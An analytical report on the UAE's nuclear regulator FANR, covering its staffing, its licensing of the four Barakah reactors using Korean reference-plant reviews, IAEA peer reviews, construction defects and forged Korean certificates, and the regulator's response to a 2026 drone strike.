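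The main danger is that many foreigners could leave at the same time. Their contracts might end together, another country might start hiring, or families might decide to go home because of a war. The team therefore recommended having enough competent Emiratis to keep facilities safe "in all potential circumstances". By the time a drone hit Barakah in May 2026, roughly four in five of FANR's employees were Emirati, so the regulator was much less exposed to a sudden departure of foreigners than in 2011.

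Viktorsson held a similar view. "This country cannot rely completely on us expatriates," he said in 2015, adding that Emiratis had to take over all areas of the work. FANR was more cautious in 2016, when it told the Vienna conference that it would give Emiratis increasingly responsible posts while keeping some international experts.

FANR has a good technical reason to keep some foreign experts. All the UAE's reactors share one design and one operator, so an Emirati who spends a whole career at FANR will know that design very well but may never see how another type of reactor fails or how another operator hides a problem. FANR can send staff abroad on secondment, but a foreigner who has worked for 20 years at several plants brings that experience on the first day.

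The effect on independence is harder to judge. A foreigner is less likely to have relatives or old classmates at ENEC, and can return to a career elsewhere after a dispute. But a foreigner's right to live in the UAE usually depends on having a job there, which could discourage them from opposing a powerful employer. An Emirati is more secure in the country but may have to work with the same small group of officials for decades. FANR probably benefits from having both, as long as neither group holds nearly all the senior posts.

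FANR seems to have broadly followed the team's advice. It still had about 51 foreign employees in February 2026, only nine fewer than in 2011, when the organisation was half the size. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also achieved a reasonable balance at each level, which was the more important part of the recommendation.

### Three directors general

Emiratis were already a majority of FANR's staff in 2011, but foreigners led it for more than 16 years, from its creation until well after all four reactors were running. Viktorsson was 66 when he succeeded Travers on 1 June 2015, and he was still in charge in February 2026. The President appointed Hamad Al Kaabi to the job in June 2026.

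A long handover was probably sensible. Someone who joined FANR from university in 2010 would still have been under 40 in 2026, whereas Travers and Viktorsson each had decades of experience before they moved to Abu Dhabi. Viktorsson's 11-year tenure also gave FANR continuity from the construction of the first unit to the operation of the fourth, but it left the organisation dependent on one man, which was the kind of risk the IAEA team had warned about.

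Al Kaabi came from FANR's all-national board, where he had been deputy chairman since 2009, according to *UAE President appoints Hamad Al Kaabi as Director General* (Al Amir, 2026). He did not rise through FANR's training system, so his appointment shows that the government was ready to put an Emirati in charge, but not that FANR's trainees were able to run it. The next appointments to the posts just below his will be better evidence of the trainees' ability.

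Al Kaabi has long experience of the programme and of dealing with foreign governments and the IAEA. He also knows the board's members and past decisions far better than a newcomer would. But the director general advises the board on whether to grant licences. Travers and Viktorsson came to that job after careers in foreign regulators, whereas Al Kaabi spent more than 16 years on the board he will now advise, so he will need senior staff who are willing to question decisions he helped make.

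## How a new regulator reviewed and licensed four reactors

On 27 December 2010, ENEC applied to build the first two reactors at Barakah. The application ran to more than 9,000 pages. FANR had about 30 technical reviewers, so it adopted much of the Korean regulator's review of the same design and hired outside specialists to help with the rest.

### Writing the rules

FANR had to write the rules for reviewing ENEC's application while ENEC was preparing its documents. FANR's staff started each regulation from the IAEA's safety standards, which the nuclear law required them to take into account. Outside consultants did much of the drafting. FANR's departments and lawyers then reviewed the text, and other government bodies and the public could comment. By December 2011 FANR had issued 13 regulations and five guides and was working on 18 more documents, according to the IAEA team that visited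 that month.

The IAEA's standards mostly set out what a plant must achieve, with less detail on how to check it. FANR therefore drew on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review manual to write 21 sets of instructions for its own reviewers, covering every chapter and supplement of ENEC's safety report. Where the manual differed from FANR's rules, FANR's rules took precedence.

Viktorsson (2012), in *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE*, pointed out that the American guides suited the Korean reactor because the US commission had certified the System 80+, the design it was based on. Korean nuclear rules also resemble American ones. This saved FANR a lot of time, but it meant that American, Korean and Emirati reviewers might all overlook the same problem.

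The IAEA team raised the more practical concern that FANR's staff could apply a foreign guide without knowing why it set a particular limit. The team suggested training them in the technical background and tracking changes to the foreign documents.

### What the reference plant provided

A reference plant is an already licensed reactor of the same design, whose safety review a new regulator can partly reuse. According to a UAE report published by the IAEA (2012), ENEC based its safety report on the one for Shin Kori 3 and 4, which the Korean authorities had allowed KEPCO's group to build in 2008. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety gave FANR its safety evaluations of that plant and of the standard APR-1400 design. The institute also ran workshops and answered FANR's written questions about why it had accepted particular sections.

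Viktorsson explained the limits of this help in an article for Nuclear Engineering International shortly before ENEC applied. He wrote that FANR could not delegate its responsibility to another regulator, but it could use a foreign review to supplement its own. FANR would first have to decide whether ENEC had supplied enough information to justify accepting the foreign regulator's conclusions.

FANR could see from the Korean material how Korean specialists had judged the APR-1400 design, but the material had one large gap because nobody had yet operated the reactor. Shin Kori 3, the first APR-1400 in the world, was still under construction when FANR licensed construction at Barakah in 2012.

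### Which topics got a full review

FANR sorted the sections of the application into two categories. In Category 1, FANR carried out a full independent review. In Category 2, it mainly checked the Korean institute's review and adopted it as its own. A section went into Category 1 if any one of these statements was true:

- it involved new technology with a significant effect on safety;
- operating experience or research since the Korean approval had raised new safety questions;
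- the equipment or activity contributed significantly to the plant's overall risk;
- conditions specific to the UAE affected it;
- the design differed from Shin Kori in some other way.

A section could go into Category 2 only if all of these were true:

- ENEC's documents gave the reviewer enough information to judge the other four points;
- the Korean requirements were consistent with FANR's and satisfied them;
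- the Korean institute had clearly explained the technical basis of its review;
- no design change since Shin Kori had a significant effect on safety;
- no change in how the plant would operate had a significant effect on safety.

A section that failed any Category 2 test went into Category 1, so doubtful cases got the fuller review. About 40 per cent of the sections ended up in Category 1 and 60 per cent in Category 2.

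Local differences kept FANR from simply adopting the Korean conclusions. South Korea's electricity grid runs at 60 hertz and the UAE's at 50. An ordinary electric motor built for 60 hertz turns about a sixth more slowly at 50, so a pump copied from Shin Kori would move less water. The UAE plant also had to cope with warmer seawater, dust and sandstorms. FANR did use the Korean regulator's rules for routine radioactive discharges.

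The criterion on overall risk was the best protection against a Korean mistake because it required independent review of the systems most likely to contribute to a serious accident, even if they were identical to those at Shin Kori. But the calculation that identifies those systems can be wrong. A Korean error in a section that everyone considered minor could also have passed straight into FANR's evaluation.

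A FANR panel, chaired by the director of nuclear safety, approved the categories on 7 December 2010, 20 days before ENEC formally applied. The panel presumably worked from drafts or from the Korean safety report. Approving the categories early let the reviewers start quickly, but the panel could not yet have known whether ENEC's final documents were adequate, which was the first test for Category 2.

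FANR's final evaluation had 223 sections. If the same proportions held, about 90 needed a full review and about 130 needed a check. Without outside help, each of the 30 reviewers would have had about three full reviews and four or five checks to complete over 18 months. The sections varied greatly in difficulty, but that workload does not look impossible.

### Three groups of outside specialists

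A technical support organisation is an outside body of specialists that a regulator hires to analyse safety documents or assist inspections. FANR contracted three consortia for the construction review:

- Baynuna Nuclear Energy Services and Information Systems Laboratories;
- Numark Associates, AMEC NSS, TÜV Nord and the Finnish research centre VTT;
- Riskaudit, the joint venture of the French and German safety institutes IRSN and GRS.

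The contracts covered about 18 person-years of work. The IAEA team estimated that this was half of the total effort, so the whole review would have taken about 36 person-years.

The consortia supplied skills that FANR did not have. In World Nuclear News' *UAE regulatory experience provides lessons for SMR deployment* (2020), Ian Grant, FANR's former deputy director general for operations, gave the example of fire protection. The application had a chapter on the subject, but FANR had no fire protection engineer, so it hired one through a contract.

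Firms with this kind of expertise often work for plant owners as well. FANR made bidders identify potential conflicts of interest, and its contracts required the firms it hired to disclose new ones immediately. This safeguard depends on the firms being honest about their other clients.

The IAEA team said FANR had to be an "intelligent customer", which means knowing enough about the work it buys to specify it, judge the result and reject it if necessary. The team was satisfied that FANR could do this. FANR's own employees directed every part of the review, and the regulator had created a chief scientist post to resolve disputes between experts.

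That judgement seems reasonable for subjects in which FANR had experienced staff. It is harder to accept for fire protection, where FANR hired outsiders because it had no specialist. An experienced reactor engineer could still check whether the argument was complete and addressed FANR's rules, but would be less likely than a specialist to notice a subtle technical mistake. The team also found a weakness in inspections, where FANR had no clear procedure for supervising consultants and evaluating their work.

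### Who drafted, who checked and who decided

FANR divided the application into seven technical work packages, plus one for combining the results. A FANR employee led each technical package, with a counterpart from one of the consortia. The work then went through these steps:

1. Reviewers from FANR and the consortium proposed questions for ENEC. The FANR leader approved, changed or rejected each one.
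2. ENEC answered in writing. The two sides also met every week, and specialists held workshops, but they could settle a technical issue only through the written process.
3. The consortium's leader was responsible for drafting the assigned sections of the safety evaluation, although FANR's reviewers wrote some sections too.
4. The FANR leader or other FANR reviewers checked the drafts and took responsibility for the final text.
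5. The director general made a recommendation to the all-Emirati board, which decided.

FANR controlled the questions and the conclusions, but contractors wrote much of the first draft. A first draft has a lot of influence because reviewers notice errors more easily than omissions. Since FANR controlled the questions, its leaders could pursue a subject that a contractor had overlooked.

FANR asked ENEC almost 2,000 questions, according to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the licence. Some required new data or further documents and others only clearer wording, so the total is a weak measure of how demanding the review was.

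### How much work the review took

Published figures for the total effort differ. In July 2012 FANR said that more than 200 people had spent over 150 person-years on the review, about four times the total implied by the IAEA team's figures. *Role of the Regulatory Authority* (Viktorsson 2013) repeated the higher figure. Grant later recalled that the review took the equivalent of about 30 full-time FANR staff and a similar number from the contractors, which would come to about 90 person-years over 18 months.

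These figures may measure different things. FANR may have extended its contracts after the IAEA team's visit, and the 2012 total could include managers, Korean specialists and the extra work that followed the Fukushima accident. But 150 person-years in 18 months equals 100 people working full time. FANR had 159 employees in July 2012, many of them in administration or radiation protection. If the highest figure is right, outsiders probably did well over half the work.

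The difference matters to any country that wants to copy the method. At 36 person-years, each of the 223 sections took an average of about two months of one person's time, compared with about eight months at 150 person-years.

### Starting with small licences

The dates below come from the IAEA team and two ENEC web pages, *Regulatory Licenses* and *Operational Safety*. The date of the first construction licence is the day the board approved it.

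| Licence | Application | Granted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site selection | 2 February 2010 | 28 February 2010 | 26 days |
| Site preparation | 21 April 2010 | 8 July 2010 | 11 weeks |
| Limited construction | 21 April 2010 | 8 July 2010 | 11 weeks |
| Construction, units 1 and 2 | 27 December 2010 | 17 July 2012 | Almost 19 months |
| Construction, units 3 and 4 | March 2013 | September 2014 | 18 months |
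| Operation, unit 1 | March 2015 | February 2020 | Almost 5 years |
| Operation, unit 2 | March 2015 | March 2021 | 6 years |
| Operation, unit 3 | March 2017 | June 2022 | Over 5 years |
| Operation, unit 4 | March 2017 | November 2023 | Over 6½ years |

FANR granted the site selection licence within a month. It did not yet have a regulation for that kind of licence, so it told ENEC by letter what to submit. The speed is less concerning because the licence only allowed ENEC to study and choose a site, and did not approve Barakah itself. Most countries do not require a licence for site selection, but the UAE's nuclear law does. ENEC had to report every year and keep its records for the life of the plant.

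FANR also handled the two licences of July 2010 by letter. The site preparation licence covered only work that did not affect nuclear safety, so ENEC was preparing the ground at Barakah two years before FANR decided the site was suitable for a reactor.

The limited construction licence was in effect a manufacturing licence. Large parts such as the reactor vessel take years to make, and ENEC wanted to order them early. FANR questioned ENEC about the industrial codes and quality assurance it would use, then approved 13 types of item and later added two more. Factories had started making some of them by December 2011. If FANR had then refused the full construction licence, ENEC would have had expensive parts and nowhere to install them, so each early licence made a later refusal harder.

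### Fukushima in the middle of the review

In March 2011, less than three months into the construction review, a tsunami cut off power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The Korean institute had finished its review of Shin Kori before anyone could learn from the accident, so FANR could not rely on that review alone.

On 4 July 2011 FANR asked ENEC to assess Barakah using the European "stress test", a method for examining how a plant would cope with extreme events that disable several safety systems. ENEC submitted its report on 30 December, according to ENEC (2012). It committed itself to several changes, including:

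- waterproof doors against extreme floods;
- batteries that last longer;
- connections for pumping in cooling water from outside;
- links that let the units share emergency generators;
- better instruments in the used fuel pools.

The changes were similar to those at Shin Kori, so the reference plant was still useful. FANR made a specific request and obtained design improvements before it granted the licence, but it required ENEC to commit to completing some of the follow-up work later.

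### Permission to operate

Before granting an operating licence, FANR had to assess the finished plant and the people who would run it. ENEC applied for units 1 and 2 in March 2015, more than a year before it set up Nawah. The application came to about 14,000 pages, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. FANR made around 2,000 requests for further information and carried out more than 185 inspections before it licensed unit 1 in February 2020.

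The Korean evaluations were less useful at this stage. Grant thought that design and safety assessments "travel quite well between countries", as do some operating procedures. But a Korean review could not show whether Nawah's staff were ready. FANR examined and certified the control room operators itself. According to an ENEC factsheet, there are 72 of them, including 42 Emiratis.

FANR's evaluation for the operating licence had 228 sections and a summary of its inspectors' findings. Most of the nearly five-year wait was therefore not spent reading the application. In February 2018, when unit 1 was almost built, the energy newsletter MEES reported that FANR was still not ready to license it.

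Units 2, 3 and 4 followed over the next four years. All four reactors share a design and a site, so FANR could reuse its own earlier work as well as the Korean institute's. Grant said that later applications needed significantly fewer staff and contractors. Reusing work also meant that FANR could have repeated an early mistake across all four units.

### The Korean institute and the plant's owner

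The IAEA team noticed an instance where the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) "appeared to be providing a service to ENEC". The team did not describe the service, but it warned FANR to watch for conflicts of interest.

FANR planned to adopt the institute's conclusions for about 60 per cent of the application's sections. If the institute was also helping the applicant, ENEC, it had a reason to avoid criticising ENEC's plans. Even if it wasn't, it would have found it awkward to tell FANR that it had been wrong to approve Shin Kori.

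The IAEA team had a similar problem, because one of its 13 members worked for the Korean institute and was among the five who covered licensing, review and inspection at FANR. The team's favourable verdict on how FANR organised the construction review therefore deserves a little less weight, although the other four reviewers came from elsewhere and the team did publish its warning.

FANR does not appear to have answered the warning in public. It had no formal duty to, because the team did not make the warning a numbered recommendation or suggestion. FANR continued to work closely with the institute, whose staff joined some FANR inspections in 2012 as observers or consultants. A later FANR presentation to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) lists secondments, monthly reports on operating experience and access to information that South Korea had classified. FANR clearly valued the relationship.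 The Category 1 reviews gave it some protection, because FANR and its American and European contractors reached their own conclusions in them, but the Category 2 sections had much less.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

In November 2012, four months after FANR licensed construction, a scandal broke over parts in Korean reactors. The National reported that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates since 2003, covering 7,682 components. South Korea shut down two reactors.

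A FANR team already in the country for a planned quality inspection questioned KEPCO. FANR also received information from ENEC and asked the Korean institute for an update. FANR initially judged that the matter had "minimal relevance" to Barakah.

FANR reacted quickly, but its first assessment relied on the builder, the owner and a Korean institute that had not prevented the forgeries, and the assessment soon looked too optimistic. In May 2013 Korean investigators found substandard control cables with fabricated certificates at three working reactors, which had to shut down. A later audit found that six state-approved testing bodies had not tested adequately, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*.

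The scandal also affected the reference plant, Shin Kori 3. Cables there from JS Cable, one of the suppliers involved, failed critical tests in late 2013, and KEPCO's subsidiary had to find a replacement. After a separate recall of valves, the reactor started up in January 2016, about two years late, according to The National. The delay affected Barakah because Nawah's operators needed experience observing a working APR-1400. MEES reported that FANR could not license unit 1 until the operators had enough of this experience.

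The forgeries showed that FANR could not extend its trust in Korean design reviews to Korean parts. They did not show that the APR-1400 design was unsafe, since a design review can be correct even if a factory later supplies a bad cable. FANR's own inspections supported this conclusion about parts. By October 2012, three supplier inspections that year had produced 19 findings, while 11 site inspections had produced 10, though FANR judged most findings to have a low impact on safety.

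FANR then inspected Barakah and its suppliers for counterfeit and fraudulent items, and checked how ENEC and KEPCO were looking for them. Thomson reported that FANR had found none at Barakah by April 2016.

How reassuring that is depends on how many certificates FANR checked, which Thomson does not give. Korean officials found that 0.9 per cent of the certificates at eight reactors that were offline or under construction were forged, according to AFP's *S. Korea finds forged reactor safety documents* (2013). Suppose the rate at Barakah had been the same. The chance of finding at least one forgery in a random sample of n certificates would be:

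1 − 0.991ⁿ

If inspectors check 100 certificates, the chance of finding at least one forgery is about 60 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, they would need to check 332. This assumes they recognise every forgery. They can do that only by contacting the laboratory named on the certificate or testing the part again. If the laboratory invented the result, only a new test will reveal it.

### The owner's target date

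FANR's board approved the construction licence on 17 July 2012, 16 days after ENEC's target date for the first concrete, and construction began the same month. That was close to schedule for a first review of this size by a regulator less than three years old.

There is an innocent explanation, since a regulator can reasonably plan its work around an applicant's schedule. FANR set its own timetable in January 2011, just after ENEC applied, and Viktorsson said that it completed the main licensing work on schedule. FANR had hired contractors partly for their ability to keep to a schedule. The review also led to changes in the plant.

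FANR accepted parts of the application on the condition that ENEC update its safety report, complete the Fukushima work and send further evidence that certain technical solutions met FANR's requirements. Regulators often leave details open at this stage because they will examine the final design before allowing the plant to operate. But a design is much harder to correct after the builders have poured the concrete. An outsider would need to know how serious the open points were to tell whether FANR was being practical or giving way.

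The second construction licence also took about as long as the first, even though units 3 and 4 were copies of units 1 and 2 and Grant said later reviews needed far fewer resources. That suggests FANR worked to a planned date both times. It doesn't show that FANR lowered its standards to meet the date, since the 18-month plan may have allowed enough time.

FANR finished reviewing the construction licence application almost exactly when ENEC needed it to, so the review was not a hard test of FANR's promise to put safety before the schedule.

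## The regulator's record: outside reviews, delays, defects and a drone strike

Most of the outside evidence on how well FANR works comes from review missions led by the IAEA. FANR counts 11 in 13 years, according to TRENDS MENA's *9 licences issued over 13 years for Barakah Nuclear Power Plant*. Some examined FANR, and others looked at the plant's operator or the emergency services.

### How an IAEA peer review works

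A government has to invite the IAEA, then assess itself against the agency's safety standards and send in the results. The IAEA assembles a team, mostly of people who do similar work in other countries. The team visits for a week or two and reports where the host falls short.

The IAEA reviewed FANR in December 2011. It had trained FANR's staff in the self-assessment method in April, and the review team's leaders came in June to agree on the scope. FANR handed over its self-assessment on 30 September. Over ten days, the reviewers interviewed managers and staff, visited ENEC and the Barakah site, and watched FANR's inspectors at work in a medical facility and an industrial one. The IAEA report contains recommendations, suggestions and a list of good practices that other countries might copy.

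The reviewers cannot compel anyone to produce a document or correct a fault. The IAEA describes such missions as "peer reviews, not inspections or audits". When it gave the UAE a report on its nuclear infrastructure, the IAEA explained that it publishes such reports 90 days after delivery unless the government objects in writing (IAEA 2018). The reports on FANR in 2011, on emergency plans in 2015 and on the plant's operator in 2017 are public, and all three contain criticism.

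| Date | Subject of the review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Preparations for building a plant | Progress mostly in line with IAEA guidance |
| December 2011 | FANR and the laws it applies | Suitable for that stage, but waste policy and emergency roles unsettled |
| January–February 2015 | Follow-up on FANR | 43 of 48 findings addressed |
| March 2015 | Emergency plans for Barakah | Clear structure, but plans not fully consistent |
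| September–October 2017 | Readiness of the plant's operator | 10 recommendations and 11 suggestions |
| June–July 2018 | Preparations for starting the plant | 10 recommendations and 7 suggestions |
| September 2019 | Follow-up on emergency plans | Most recommendations closed |
| 2022 | Follow-up on the operator | All findings from 2017 resolved |
| October 2026 | Response to the drone strike | Effective response, with further strengthening advised |
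| November 2026 | How FANR learns from operating experience | Good practices and areas to develop |

The UAE also hosted the 2014 mission on nuclear accounting and a 2015 review of how it protects workers from radiation. Seven international reviewers examined worker protection again in 2022 and found significant improvements, according to Gulf Today's *IAEA experts conclude UAE made significant improvements towards occupational radiation protection* (2022).

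### No full review of FANR since the reactors started

The 2011 review was the IAEA's first in a country well advanced in preparing for its first nuclear plant. The team was satisfied that FANR could handle the activities it was then regulating and had suitable plans for later ones. It wanted the government to finish a national policy on radioactive waste "in the shortest timeframe" and to decide what each organisation would do in an emergency.

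A ten-member team returned in early 2015, again led by Carl-Magnus Larsson, the head of Australia's radiation regulator. According to the IAEA (2015), the team found that the UAE had addressed 43 of the 48 findings from 2011, or about 90 per cent. But the 2011 report warns that the number of findings does not measure the quality of a regulator. A finding may concern anything from a missing document to a serious gap.

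The 2015 team also recommended that FANR improve how it applies its rules on transporting radioactive material, and work with the health authorities on reference doses for medical scans. It asked the government to complete a system of fines and repeated the request for a national waste policy. In 2018 another IAEA team was still asking the UAE to approve and carry out its arrangements for waste.

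The fines took longer, since the Cabinet did not issue the current list until October 2025. FANR seems to have acted faster on the findings it could deal with alone than the government did on the waste policy and the fines.

The UAE does not appear to have hosted a second full regulatory review. The 2015 team mainly checked progress since 2011, so the last broad outside examination of FANR took place before construction began on the first reactor. At that time, FANR was mostly reviewing documents. It now oversees four working reactors and must judge whether the operator is investigating faults properly and whether a reactor is fit to restart after maintenance. Later missions covered parts of that work. Outsiders would probably learn more about FANR from a second full review than from any other single piece of evidence.

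### Emergency plans that did not match

The emergency review of March 2015 was more critical, although the resulting IAEA *EPREV Report* (2015) praised the national system for handling emergencies. By then the UAE had defined the roles that the 2011 team found unclear. The plant and the outside authorities also planned to put their emergency centres together in Ruwais, the nearest town.

But FANR's own arrangements did "not appear sufficient". The regulator had to supply qualified people for at least eight posts in the emergency organisation outside the plant. Its plan did not describe those posts or explain how FANR would keep them staffed during a long emergency.

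The emergency plans for inside and outside the plant were also inconsistent. ENEC expected about 17,000 construction workers and other non-essential staff on the site when unit 1 began operating, because the other units would still be under construction. The plant's plan was to evacuate all of them in a serious emergency. The outside authorities would have to receive them and might have to check them for contamination, but the authorities' plan did not mention the evacuation.

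Seven reviewers came back in September 2019. The IAEA reported that most of the recommendations had been closed by then, but the government's strategy for protecting the public was still a draft. FANR gave unit 1 its operating licence five months later.

### Hans Blix's advisory board

The UAE also set up its own panel of outside advisers, the International Advisory Board. The Ministry of Presidential Affairs announced in February 2010 that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, would lead it, as Emirates 24/7 reported in *Blix to head nuclear board*. Its members included Jukka Laaksonen, who had led Finland's nuclear regulator, and Sir John Rose of the engineering company Rolls-Royce. The board reviewed the programme twice a year and reported directly to the country's leaders, according to ENEC's *International Advisory Board*.

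The board gave a favourable first report but asked for more attention to fuel supply, waste disposal and the protection of facilities, according to The National's *UAE's nuclear power programme on track*. The board also wanted faster work on rules for nuclear imports and exports, and on a law on who would pay for damage after an accident, Emirates 24/7 reported.

The board could examine any part of the programme, including the relationship between FANR and ENEC, and its reports were public. But the government chose the board's members and could ignore their advice. The board last met in October 2017, more than two years before FANR licensed the first reactor, so it never reviewed the plant in operation. The UAE was still citing the board as a safeguard in March 2019.

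### Why unit 1 started late

ENEC originally planned to begin commercial operation of unit 1 in 2017. That September, an IAEA team examining the operator, Nawah, found the unit 96 per cent complete. Fuel loading was expected in 2018, but the date was being reconsidered.

The IAEA team listed 21 issues. Nawah had to finish its surveillance programme (the schedule of tests that confirms safety equipment still works) and the procedures for carrying it out. It also needed to supervise maintenance contractors better and tighten control over the design changes the builders were making. If a contractor moves a valve and nobody updates the operating procedure or the training, an operator may later reach for the wrong valve.

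ENEC and KEPCO marked the completion of unit 1 in March 2018. In May ENEC postponed fuel loading to the end of 2019 or early 2020 after what it called "a comprehensive operational readiness review" by Nawah, Nuclear Engineering International reported. A few weeks later, an IAEA team reviewing the country's nuclear infrastructure said that the operator still had to finalise its arrangements for operational readiness (IAEA, 2018). The team made ten recommendations and seven suggestions in total, according to Technical Review Middle East's *IAEA reviews the UAE's nuclear development*.

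Published dates allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay came from the operators not being ready. Unit 1 entered commercial operation 14 months after receiving its operating licence. At that pace, it would have needed the licence by October 2016 to enter service by the end of 2017. FANR granted it in February 2020, at least 40 months later. Construction was already complete for the last 23 of those months, so readiness can account for roughly half of the delay. The rest had built up before construction was complete. The two parts are not fully separate, since the builders had less reason to hurry if the operators were not ready.

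The 23-month wait for fuel was expensive. Each unit now generates about 10 terawatt-hours a year, so the UAE had to produce up to 19 terawatt-hours in other ways, mostly by burning gas.

This delay is the best public evidence that FANR would not license a reactor just because the owner had finished building it. The evidence would be stronger if ENEC had wanted to start and FANR had refused. MEES reported in February 2018 that FANR was not ready to license the unit, but ENEC presented the later date as the result of Nawah's own review, and FANR does not appear to have issued a formal refusal. Nawah may have agreed that it was not ready. Electricity demand had also grown much more slowly than the government forecast in 2008, so the country could wait.

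### Voids in the concrete

Builders at Barakah found voids, pockets that the wet concrete had not filled, in the containment building of unit 3 and smaller ones in that of unit 2. A containment building is the thick concrete structure around a reactor, meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

KEPCO, the builder, detected the voids and ENEC confirmed them. As the construction licence holder, ENEC then formally notified FANR, according to ENEC's *Quality Assurance in Action at Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant*. KEPCO and the Hyundai-Samsung joint venture took part in the investigation, and ENEC hired an independent concrete expert to verify the results. FANR reviewed the repair plans and then the repairs. ENEC (2019) announced that the work on both units was complete by October 2019.

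The reporting system worked here. The builder told the owner, and the owner told the regulator. The episode is weaker evidence that FANR's inspections worked, because FANR did not find the voids. ENEC's two statements do not give the size or number of the voids, or mention any penalty or any tests that FANR ordered itself. They also do not show how closely FANR questioned the repair plan.

The public learned about the voids late. ENEC acknowledged them on its website on 4 December 2018, after Korean newspapers had reported cracks at the plant. *Gulf nuclear ambition*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, reports that Christer Viktorsson, then FANR's director general, acknowledged that the defects in unit 3 had been found in 2017.

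The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists the voids as one cause of Barakah's delays, but ENEC says the repairs did not affect the schedule. If unit 1 had no voids, as ENEC states, they could not have delayed it. The dates also favour ENEC on units 2 and 3, since unit 2 received its operating licence 17 months after the repairs were complete and unit 3 more than two and a half years after. FANR could still have spent some of that time checking the repaired concrete.

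### The drone strike of 17 May 2026

The strike came during a war in the Middle East, after weeks of Iranian drone and missile attacks on the UAE. Three drones crossed the country's western border. The UAE intercepted two, and the third set fire to an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter. The UAE told the IAEA that radiation levels were normal and nobody was hurt, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). The government blamed pro-Iranian militants in Iraq, according to Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*.

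Unit 3 spent about a day on its diesel generators. A plant that loses both its outside power supply and its diesel generators is in a station blackout, with no normal means of powering its cooling pumps. The 2015 emergency review noted that station blackouts dominated the calculated risk of damage to Barakah's reactor cores. The reviewers said this reinforced the need for a response that would still work when power failed.

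The diesels worked on 17 May. If they had failed, the operators could have used the backup measures that ENEC agreed to add after the Fukushima accident.

FANR said it was monitoring the incident closely. It also said the strike had not affected the safety of the plant or the readiness of its essential systems, as Hilotin reported in *Electrical generator fire outside Barakah Plant perimeter did not affect its safety*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, visited Barakah in early June and praised the staff on duty for their quick response. But on 5 June he told the IAEA's board that the attack was a "serious compromise of nuclear safety", according to Gulf Times' *UAE nuclear plant attack 'serious compromise of nuclear safety'* (2026).

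The two statements are compatible if FANR meant only that the reactor's own safety systems were working. But the strike left unit 3 with one fewer layer of protection than usual, so FANR's wording was too reassuring. Grossi also suggested that recent attacks might require re-examining the layout of external power lines, as World Nuclear News reported in *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026).

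Hamad Al Kaabi, by then FANR's director general, visited Barakah on 18 June and met the response teams and FANR's resident inspectors, who now number eight, up from five in 2016. He told the inspection teams to keep checking the plant under all operating conditions, as Rasheed (2026) reported in *UAE regulator intensifies oversight of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant operations and safety*.

In October six IAEA specialists spent eight days examining the response, at the government's request. They visited the damaged area and met senior staff from FANR and the plant. They praised the quick restoration of outside power, FANR's "effective regulatory oversight", and the changes to procedures and training since the strike. They recommended:

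- stronger arrangements for emergency preparedness and response;
- more reliable and resilient critical infrastructure;
- better coordination, so that safety and security measures work together.

The third recommendation reflects the number of organisations that share the task. FANR can require guards, barriers and backup generators, but it does not operate air defences or the national grid. The 2011 and 2015 reviews also found gaps in coordination between the plant, FANR and the emergency services.

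The published summary of the October mission is general. It leaves out what FANR's inspectors did during the day on diesel power, whether they asked for anything the operator had not already done, and which infrastructure needs to become more resilient. Some of these details could help an attacker, so the UAE has a good reason to withhold them. FANR could still publish a timeline of its own decisions without revealing much that an attacker could use.

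### Doubts about the reactor design

Paul Dorfman, a British nuclear energy specialist, has been one of the plant's most persistent critics. In The Conversation's *Why is the UAE where solar energy is abundant about to open*, he argued that the reactors might not withstand a plane crash or military attack. He was particularly worried that they have no core catcher, a structure beneath the reactor that holds molten fuel if it burns through the vessel. He also cited faulty safety valves and cracked concrete in all four containment buildings.

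Core catchers are common in recent European designs. The Korean design instead floods the space around the reactor vessel with water to cool the molten fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified a version of the APR-1400 without a core catcher in 2019, so the lack of one at Barakah does not show that FANR accepted an omission other competent regulators would reject. Specialists can reasonably disagree about whether the extra protection is worth the cost.

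Dorfman also quoted the head of the French company Areva, who had compared the design to "a car without airbags and seatbelts", according to Power Technology's *Divided opinion inside the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant*. Areva led one of the groups that lost the Barakah contract to KEPCO, so its opinion of the winning design was not impartial. ENEC found voids in the concrete of two units and says the other two had none. Voids and cracks are different defects, but ENEC's account still does not support the claim about all four buildings.

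The May 2026 strike confirmed the critics' warning that someone might attack the plant. It also showed that an attacker could cause a safety problem without going near the reactor. It did not test the critics' argument about the building, because a small drone hitting a generator is very different from an airliner hitting the containment.

There is also an unresolved dispute about whether counterfeit parts were installed at Barakah. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that some apparently were and that few details had emerged about replacing them. FANR said in 2016 that it had found none.

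### Qatar's complaint

Qatar raised its objections with the IAEA in March 2019. In a letter reported by Dawn, it said a radioactive plume could reach its capital, Doha, in 5 to 13 hours. Doha is roughly 160 kilometres from Barakah, so this would require winds of about 12 to 32 kilometres an hour, which are not unusual. Qatar gets much of its drinking water from desalinated Gulf seawater, so a leak into the sea could be as serious as one into the air.

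Qatar also complained that there was no cooperation with neighbouring states on disaster planning, and that the reactor was relatively untested, with only one of its type in commercial operation, according to Daily Sabah's *Qatar asks atomic body to intervene over UAE nuclear threat* (2019). The UAE had cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar in 2017, so Qatar had political reasons to complain. But the dispute also made the lack of joint disaster planning more serious, because governments without diplomatic ties will struggle to coordinate a response to a radioactive leak.

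Al Kaabi, the UAE's representative at the IAEA, replied in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE refutes false claims about safety of Barakah nuclear power plant* (2019). He pointed to more than ten peer reviews with public reports, the Blix board and a "competent independent" regulator. He invited neighbours to raise questions through the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

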